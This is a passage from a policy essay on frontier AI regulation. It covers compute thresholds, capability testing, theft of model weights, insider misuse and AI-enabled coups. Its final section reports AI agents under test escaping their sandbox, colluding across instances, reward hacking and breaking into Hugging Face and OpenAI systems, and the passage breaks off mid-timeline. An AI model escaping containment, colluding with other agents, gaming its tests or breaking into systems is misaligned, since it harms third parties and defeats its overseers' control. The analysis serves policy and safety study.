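*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, credits compute with some practical advantages. Developers can estimate it before they build the model, and the companies that run data centres may be able to check the figure. Early estimates matter most for unreleased models, because regulators can learn about a model before it is finished and ready to test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can happen while the model is still in training.

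### What the count leaves out

A statute also has to settle which operations count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list some hard cases. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, and a statute would have to say whether the computation that produced the text counts. It would also have to say whether to count the repeated part twice when a run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved copy, and when training ends for a model that keeps learning while customers use it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found no standard method for deciding what to include, and only one public set of guidelines, which came from an industry group. The EU has since decided that a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than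 a third of the original training compute.

Training compute has become a weaker guide to capability, and lawyers can do less about that than about unsettled definitions. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such models do better with more time to think, so their ability depends partly on how much computation the user can afford. They add that o1-mini, a far smaller version, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites other ways to reach frontier capability while staying below the threshold, such as giving a smaller existing model further training or reusing parts of other models.

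The largest companies have taken this route too. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to *AI software progress* by the research group Epoch AI. The company put its effort into the later stages of training, on a smaller model. One reason, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, is that a run of 10^27 FLOP would probably have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

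Outsiders often cannot tell which side of a compute threshold a model is on. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's database listed three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that in practice SB 53's main duties would cover only the developers of those three models, xAI and OpenAI. But METR's summary of the laws names Anthropic and Google among the companies they govern. Developers know how much compute they used, but they publish so little that Epoch AI has had to estimate the totals for several models indirectly.

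### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual fall in the computation required for a given ability. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) estimates a faster fall of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

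| Annual fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1 year |
| 50-fold (high end of the range) | 7 months |

The range is wide because the data are poor. Developers often keep their compute figures secret, and benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful for tracking progress. The estimates also depend heavily on the statistical method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a weighted average for its headline figure, but the median of the same data is about 16×.

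Part of the fall in the compute needed for a given ability comes from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of the training compute. A distilled model needs a larger one to learn from, so models trained with more compute will often reach a new ability first, and smaller copies will follow. In that case, even a high threshold gives officials some warning of what smaller models will soon be able to do. The warning may be short, though, since o1-mini came out alongside o1.

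The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so more and more models pass any fixed threshold. When the Biden administration chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It also projected about ten by 2026, but Epoch AI's database listed three in May 2026. Growth may be slower than expected, or companies may be disclosing less.

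Europe already has this problem at its lower threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update. A review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, but it had not committed to an update.

Legislators have reasons both to raise the compute threshold and to lower it. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, worries that a rule meant for a handful of systems will end up covering a couple of hundred, which is a reason to raise it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments must lower the threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute. A threshold meant to capture the newest and most capable models must rise with the frontier, but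 one meant to keep a specific ability under supervision, such as designing a pathogen, must fall as that ability requires less compute, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long. Eventually a single consumer chip might be enough to produce the ability, and limits on compute would stop working.

### Newsom's veto and the case for a filter

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

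In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or even more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system, and would have applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

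The following month, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that a threshold only selects which models to examine. Regulators would test every model above it for dangerous abilities and impose restrictions only where the tests found them. Testing every new model instead would be expensive, and startups would suffer most. Other measures, such as the number of users, become available only after release, when it may be too late. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also recommends compute as an "initial filter". The report that Newsom commissioned recommends the same role for compute thresholds if lawmakers use them at all.

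Treating compute as a filter is a good answer to the complaint that it does not measure risk, since a filter does not have to, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about false security, because nobody examines the models that the filter misses. SB 1047 would also have used compute as more than a filter, because its duties would have applied to every covered model, whether or not a test had found anything dangerous.

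A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and imposes most of its duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His objection about smaller models applies at least as strongly to this law, although its duties are lighter. An early draft would have required the state's attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, but CSIS notes that legislators dropped the idea. The EU's system is more flexible because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it matches the most advanced models, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't match them.

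### What tests can show

Newsom wanted the law to look at a system's "actual risks", which suggests testing what a model can do. If a model breaks into a secure computer during a test, that is strong evidence that it can do so. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the same model might succeed with better instructions, more time or hacking tools. *Beyond Training*'s point about the computation used to run a model also applies, since an evaluator who spends a few hundred dollars per attempt learns little about what a government could do with the same weights and a million dollars. A test therefore sets a lower bound on a model's ability, and nobody knows how far above it the true limit lies.

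Safety filters can also hide an ability, since a model that refuses a task looks much like one that cannot do it. When OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills in July 2026, it therefore turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models, one of them still unreleased, got out of their isolated test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, apparently because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. The break-in was better evidence of hacking ability than a score would have been. It also showed that a model can do harm during the test meant to determine whether it is dangerous.

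Scores can also overstate a model's ability. A model that finds the answers to a test will score well on tasks it cannot do. Epoch AI notes that developers can also train models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at real work. A score is a reliable lower bound on ability only if the test resembles the task that worries regulators and the model has not cheated.

The choice of which abilities to test also affects which models a law covers. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering the order was reversed, with 167 for Fable and 164 for Astra. A law with a general threshold of 165 would have covered Astra and exempted Fable, even though Fable was better at software engineering, which is closer to hacking. Testing each dangerous ability separately avoids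 this problem, but legislators or regulators would need to know in advance which abilities are dangerous.

Tests also take time and require a model that already exists. According to METR's summary, the EU's code of practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. Developers can test saved copies during training, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that some abilities may be impossible to determine until training is complete, or even then.

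They also warn that a law triggered by dangerous test results would give companies a reason not to look for them. A developer that ran no difficult tests would have no results to report. Legislators can reduce this problem by using compute to decide who must test and results only to decide what happens next, but the developer still has some control over how thoroughly it tests. Independent evaluators would help if they had enough access.

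Another option is to compare models with each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. Maldonado similarly wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. Such definitions would not go out of date as the 10^26 threshold has. But a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend partly on what competitors released in the meantime. If companies kept their most capable models secret, the public state of the art would also understate what they had.

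### Rules that attach to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate the developer instead of the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Once a company qualifies, its duties can extend to everything it does, including models still in training, in storage or used only by its own staff. A company could not avoid those duties by delaying a release or by training a capable model with slightly less compute. The proposal would have covered o1-mini because OpenAI built it.

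Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because many of the dangers come from the company's conduct and not from any one model. Regulators can approve each drug separately because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise the whole bank because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. An AI company might fail to protect a secret training method, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or combine two models that are each fairly harmless, such as a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them.

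Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers adjust their models constantly, so a law that requires a report on each new model must specify how large a change makes a model new. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in any of its systems.

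| Law or proposal | Compute trigger | Money trigger |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $100 million to train the model |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for most duties |
| EU AI Act, strictest tier for general-purpose models | More than 10^25 FLOP, with exceptions both ways | None |
| Michigan HB 4668 (bill) | None | More than $5 million of compute on the model and $100 million on all models in 12 months |
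| Sample text for an entity-based law | None | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

Many laws already combine the two approaches. SB 53 applies to a developer that has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the compute threshold, and some of the law's duties apply to the company as a whole. Michigan's bill combines a test of the developer's total spending with a very low threshold for each model. CSIS thinks the low threshold may be meant to cover cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek-R1.

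The choice of financial measure affects whether a law covers unreleased models. a16z's *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds* argues that revenue separates large companies from small ones better than compute or training costs do. The firm invests in AI startups, which would benefit from such a rule. However, a well-funded laboratory that built a powerful model and kept it for its own use might earn nothing, and would then escape most of SB 53. Anthropic's proposal accepts either high revenue or high research spending, so it would cover such a laboratory if its model also passed 10^25 FLOP.

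Critics doubt that company size is a good guide. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". A threshold based on total revenue, for instance, could cover a supermarket chain that trains a modest model to predict demand. This criticism applies less to Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI. They also consider whether a developer could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and an attempt would be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

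Dollar thresholds also go out of date, although Ball and Ramakrishnan expect them to need fewer changes than technical ones. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is about $1 billion every nine days. Some of this spending goes to serving customers and would not count as research, but a $1 billion threshold set in 2025 is already very low for the largest developers. If costs keep rising across the industry, the threshold will gradually cover companies well behind them.

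### Matching the measure to the threat

Rules based on the developer are best suited to preventing theft and insider misuse. The same security systems, hiring checks and access controls protect all of a company's models, and a spy may want a training method that isn't tied to any one model. A compute threshold would leave that method unprotected, and a dangerous test result would come too late if someone had already copied the weights.

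Regulating loss of control requires more than one measure, because a model can start to misbehave during training. Compute can show in advance which training runs deserve close monitoring. Tests can then help decide whether the company may continue training or give the model access to its internal systems. Both measures would miss a group of small models that could be dangerous working together even if no single one passed a threshold. A rule based on the developer would cover that case.

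Compute is hard to replace as the measure for a ban on superintelligence, because there is nothing to test until the system exists. But the threshold would have to keep falling as the compute needed for a given ability falls. By Epoch AI's central estimate, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would in about a year need less than 10^25, the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill.

Tests are most useful for specific dangers that a small model could pose, such as help with biological weapons, provided officials can order them for models below the compute threshold. Newsom had this threat in mind, and rules based on the developer handle it worst. If dangerous abilities became cheap enough for thousands of groups to build, most would be too small for any spending threshold to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting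 critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

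## Theft by outsiders and misuse by insiders

A group that cannot afford to train a frontier model can steal the weights of one that a richer company has trained, and that company's own employees can misuse the model because they have access to it from the start. METR gave both threats as reasons for rules that begin before release. Theft and misuse lead to harm in different ways, and a measure that prevents one can make the other easier.

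### What a thief gains from stolen weights

The weights contain most of what a developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time. At that price, a thief could have generated about 150 million words with $1,000 of computing. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights.

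Most safeguards that a developer adds before release do not work on a stolen copy. Request filters, abuse monitoring and user bans all depend on the developer's servers, so they have no effect on a thief who runs the model elsewhere. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This training stays in the weights, but a thief can remove it with some further training. A thief who took a helpful-only snapshot, which has no refusal training, could skip that step. Delaney and colleagues list the removal of refusal training among the dangers of theft, along with large-scale misuse and using the stolen model to speed up the thief's own AI research.

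If a model's weights have been stolen, the thief's copy still works after the company withdraws the model from the public. The company also usually keeps the weights, so they can still be stolen later. Delaney and colleagues therefore want companies to report who can access the weights of retired models that are still highly capable.

Unauthorised access is easier to reverse if nobody copies the weights. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a worker at an Anthropic contractor who reportedly got into the restricted environment for Mythos and let colleagues use the model. The group reportedly used it only for simple tasks, such as building websites. Anthropic could end that kind of access by closing accounts, but closing accounts would not have helped if the group had taken the weights.

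Theft can also make the original developer less careful. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, an essay on companies' security plans, considers a model that greatly speeds up AI research. If rivals can steal the model immediately, its developer has no lead, and slowing down to work on safety would let them overtake it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from national security, information security and AI companies about what it would take to protect model weights. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

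| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who pick targets at random | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
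| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, so limiting how fast data can leave the system gives security staff time to notice a theft. Copying two terabytes takes about 23 days at one megabyte a second, but less than six hours at 100 megabytes a second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, but others thought they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

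The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed deeply about how to stop a state. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore informed estimates, and a regulator who required SL4 could not be sure it would stop the attackers it is meant for.

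### Where the companies stand

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Later estimates put the leading companies well below it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, describes their security as roughly equivalent to SL3, which is not meant to stop nation-states. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4, but said that no company states its level publicly. But Anthropic has disclosed one weakness. Its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, put sophisticated insiders out of scope because stopping them would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

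These judgements are rough, but each implies that a determined state could probably steal a frontier model. RAND counted one or two cases in which a leading model of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited reports about models from Meta and Mistral. This small number is not very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

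AI may also put sophisticated attacks within reach of weaker groups. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national security programme, expects AI models to increasingly help adversaries with fewer resources. An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 is an early example of what AI agents can do. Cathedral, a security startup, reported that its agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. According to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Washington Post, the agents got in through flaws in third-party administration and sales software and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages.

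Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of internal information, but said the intrusion had not compromised model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had blocked the access the same day. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules for outside security testing. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Cathedral, a security startup, benefits if the intrusion seems alarming, while Anthropic benefits if it seems minor, but they agree on the main facts. The intrusion is good evidence that AI agents can quickly find a way into a frontier company's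 office systems, but weak evidence about the security of the weights, since the agents got in through business software.

### Stealing training methods

A thief can also take the methods a company uses to build its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to these methods, which include model designs, training techniques and ways of running a model more efficiently. Because better methods steadily reduce the computation needed for a given ability, a thief who obtains several years of unpublished improvements could save a great deal of computing power.

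Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen it before publication could have made each of their own language models much more usable, but would have needed chips, data and skilled engineers to do so. A criminal gang would therefore usually prefer the weights, while a state with its own AI industry might prefer the method. A gang could still sell a stolen method to such a state.

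Methods are harder to protect than weights because some of the most valuable would fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and many employees need to know them to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain these methods. The experts they consulted considered human routes, such as befriending or recruiting an employee, highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information they need. At the highest levels of protection, companies might also have to restrict researchers' travel and communication.

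A criminal case at OpenAI shows what such a leak might involve. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's account. Around 30 September, OpenAI staff found an encrypted recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company determined that it had been there for about two days. Prosecutors allege that an engineer who had joined in July 2025 installed it, and that he had no authority to enter the room. They say he returned on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television, and that security staff found a similar device that day in a bag containing his wallet.

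The authorities arrested the engineer on 9 October and charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Officials believe the aim was to record sensitive discussions about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI reported the device to the FBI and dismissed the engineer. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reported that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The account of what he did remains an allegation, and the defence has asked the public to withhold judgment. A law that protected only stored weights would not have covered conversations in that room, whoever planted the device.

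### What employees can do with internal models

Employees often use versions of a model that the company would not offer to the public. Kwon and Casper explain that a company accepts weaker safeguards in return for better performance because it controls its own environment and knows its users. Safety research also needs such versions. Testers learn little about whether a model could run an influence operation if it refuses to help with one, so Anthropic tested this ability using helpful-only variants of Mythos Preview.

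Staff may also be able to change how a model behaves. Customers use it through a fixed interface, but an employee with the right permissions can rewrite the instructions that guide it or connect it to other tools. Kwon and Casper warn that such an employee could redirect an internal system towards harmful goals, deliberately or through badly written instructions.

Delaney and colleagues describe three kinds of damage a rogue employee could do. The employee could use the model for an attack, such as developing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They could copy the weights and give them to someone else. Or they could sabotage the company's research, for instance by corrupting the data or tests used to build the next model. Sabotage may be the hardest to detect, and its effects could build up over successive models.

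An insider might misuse a model out of ideology or a grudge, or on behalf of a foreign government. Some would act under pressure, so Delaney and colleagues want staff to have a confidential way to report attempted coercion. Anthropic's guide for heads of security, *Zero risk isn't the job*, cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute report that found organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. An employee with a fast AI agent could do a great deal of harm in that time.

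### A standard for reporting insider risk

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, to help companies report on the risks of using AI systems internally. It covers misbehaviour by AI systems and misuse by insiders, but leaves out outside hackers unless they work with an insider. For each threat, the company would have to argue that the risk is acceptable by considering means, motive and opportunity.

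| Risk factor | The question about insiders | Evidence that the company would report |
|---|---|---|
| Means | How much more harm could someone do with the internal model than with public ones? | Trials of help with weapons development, scores on biology and hacking tests, whether the model refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Is anyone likely to try? | Background checks, breaches of security rules, the number of people flagged as a concern |
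| Opportunity | Could they do it without being caught? | How many people have each kind of access, including to weights and helpful-only versions; logging of use; results of simulated insider attacks |

The guide applies to any internal system that poses a higher risk than every system the company has released. The system may be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been trained in a new way that makes its behaviour harder to predict. The company would report at least every three months, and within 14 days of a change that undermined its previous argument for safety, whether or not it planned to release the system.

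The argument that insiders lack the means to steal or misuse a model becomes weaker as models improve. The argument that they lack a motive is weak for foreign agents, whom even excellent vetting can miss. A company's case that it is safe from insiders must therefore rest mostly on denying them the opportunity. The company can test whether it has done so by asking trusted staff to try to take the weights or misuse a model. These simulated attacks are better evidence than a written policy, provided the testers have the kind of help that a real spy might get from an intelligence service.

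Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies send the insider section to regulators confidentially, because details of vetting and monitoring would help a rogue employee avoid them. This is sensible, but the public must then rely on regulators having the skill to judge the evidence. Delaney and colleagues also warn in their guide that reports cannot replace technical safeguards.

### When the insiders run the company

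A company and the public both want to stop a rogue employee. Their interests may diverge when the danger comes from the company's leaders, who decide who has access, who reads the logs and what the next model is trained to do. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to an unreleased system. Without outside oversight, the group could gradually begin using it to gain power for itself.

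*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how this might let a small group seize control of a country. A traditional coup needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others. Advanced AI could replace many of those people. Leaders could staff an organisation with AI systems that are loyal only to them. They could also give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appeared to serve the law or the public while working for a small group. A few compromised systems might be enough, since a company could derive its whole AI workforce from them. Senior figures could also keep access to AI with superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons development to themselves. Davidson and colleagues consider government officials and foreign adversaries possible sources of secret loyalties. But they name leaders of AI projects as the greatest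 risk, in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

Research on past coups gives some reasons to doubt that insiders at an AI company could suddenly seize power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could weaken civilian control, argues that AI systems can contribute to a coup but that coordination by AI is not enough to carry one out. It draws on work that explains coups through expectations, with military units more likely to comply when they see signs that the plotters are in control and have support. AI might help plotters fake those signs, but they would still need the cooperation of people with weapons until machines had replaced those people. The study also notes that democracies now decline more often because elected leaders expand their own powers than because of classic coups. This makes a sudden takeover by insiders less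 likely, but a company's leaders could still quietly help a government watch and suppress its opponents.

There is also disagreement about when AI could enable a coup. A participant in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* thought AI would have to be very capable before such a coup was possible. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Mythos has already made some routes to a coup more plausible, because a smaller group could now cause targeted disruption. But a group that can disrupt a government's computers would still be far from able to govern in its place.

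People also disagree about how a human coup would affect the risk that AI systems seize power themselves. One view is that a successful coup would be a sign that the systems obey people, since they could have kept the power but didn't. A participant in the LessWrong version of the *AI-enabled coups* discussion replied that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to supervise it, which would make it easier for a system with its own goals to take over. If so, measures against secret misuse by leaders would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

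Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access to frontier systems for more than one group. They also want governments to oversee frontier projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The case for these measures rests on reasoning, since nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, but several of them would be useful anyway.

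Giving more groups access to a model can conflict with protecting it from theft. Restricting access leaves fewer employees for a spy to recruit, but also fewer to notice what the company's leaders are doing with the model. RAND's work suggests a partial solution, because most people who use a model never need to copy its weights. A company could let only a very small group copy the weights, while many more people use the model through a copy-resistant interface. It could also let outside auditors inspect the logs. The IAPS guide relies instead on reports from the company itself, which is a poor source of evidence about misconduct by its own leaders.

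### How much depends on capability

Any model can be stolen or misused by insiders, whether or not it is released, as some advocates of earlier rules say, but the damage depends on what the model adds to the abilities people already have. Delaney and colleagues use this standard when they ask whether internal use creates more risk than publicly available systems and other tools. If a free model can do everything the stolen one can, the theft may cost the company money but hardly makes the public less safe. For the same reason, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once anyone can download it.

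Theft of a new model is most dangerous when nobody else has anything similar, which is often before its release. Security should therefore be strictest before release, a period that product-style rules don't cover. A law could relax the required security as competitors catch up and theft becomes less dangerous.

General capability doesn't fully measure the potential damage, because a small specialised model could be worth stealing for a single dangerous skill. The damage from stolen training methods depends heavily on the thief's own chips and engineers. The harm an insider can do also depends on the model's permissions. A mediocre agent that can change production software or start training runs may do more harm inside a company than a much more capable chatbot without that access, although an employee with the same permissions could often do that harm by hand.

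The capability needed also differs between threats. Theft is already dangerous when a model can find unknown software flaws, because a thief could immediately use it for attacks. An AI-enabled coup would probably require much more, including systems that can replace large numbers of skilled and loyal people. A single capability threshold for all these threats would be too high for some or too low for others.

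### Security that rises with capability

Any model can be stolen by outsiders or misused by insiders, but the potential damage varies, so it makes sense for security duties to become stricter as models become more dangerous. The least burdensome measures could apply widely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the first two levels for protecting training methods as ordinary good practice that imposes little burden. RAND's highest level, SL5, would change how companies build data centres and how their staff work, which only the most dangerous models could justify.

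RAND doesn't specify which models need which security level, so lawmakers or companies have to decide. METR found that many company policies already link dangerous capabilities to stronger protection for weights. But according to *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, the published plans reach only SL3 or SL4, even for powerful AI. A state might still steal the most dangerous model from a company that follows such a plan.

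These duties also need to begin early because a company cannot move to SL5 as soon as a test shows that it needs to. New facilities, specialised hardware and staff vetting take time, and RAND expected some of the work to take years. If a duty began only after tests on a finished model, the weights would remain exposed while the company built the defences, and a theft in that period could not be undone. A law could make METR's advice binding by requiring a company to forecast a model's abilities and have matching security in place before training begins. If the forecast was too low, the company could stop training until its security caught up, but it would have to protect the latest snapshot in the meantime or delete it.

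The IFP proposal calls for a national programme to reach SL5, covering hardware, software, staff and facilities, because the work needed is more than individual companies are likely to do. Without such a programme, a law requiring SL5 for models above a certain capability could in effect ban training them, because no company might be able to meet the requirement.

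## Loss of control during testing and internal use

Theft and insider misuse both require someone who means to do wrong, but a model can also harm outsiders when every employee acts in good faith. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers.

### How a model can do harm before release

A model that only writes text cannot break into a computer, but companies turn it into an agent by giving it a goal, tools such as a command line or a web browser, and permissions that determine what those tools can reach. The model chooses an action, a computer carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Loss of control begins when the agent pursues its goal in a way the developer did not intend, and neither the permissions nor the staff stop it.

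Developers can lose control of an agent that is not hostile to anyone. They train agents by having them attempt many tasks and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score reflects only what a grading program checks. An agent that copies the answer may score as well as one that solves the problem, and training then makes copying more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. That agent could do no damage outside the game, but an agent that can write software and use a network has many more ways to cheat, some of which affect other people.

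### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had recently released, and on a more capable research model it never intended to release. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents ran on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each one to work alone.

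On 8 July, agents got around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The research model carried out most of the attack, with some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also taking part.

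According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also obtained credentials for internal services, such as the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into public data sets.

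Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack. The company found no tampering with the public models or software packages that users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further. The company still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and report the attack to law enforcement.

The agents also used accounts on four other online services, after finding credentials exposed on the internet. They attacked OpenAI's own network too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

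### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network during a hacking test | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of the service, rebuilt it, and resumed hacking tests |
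| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice the attack |
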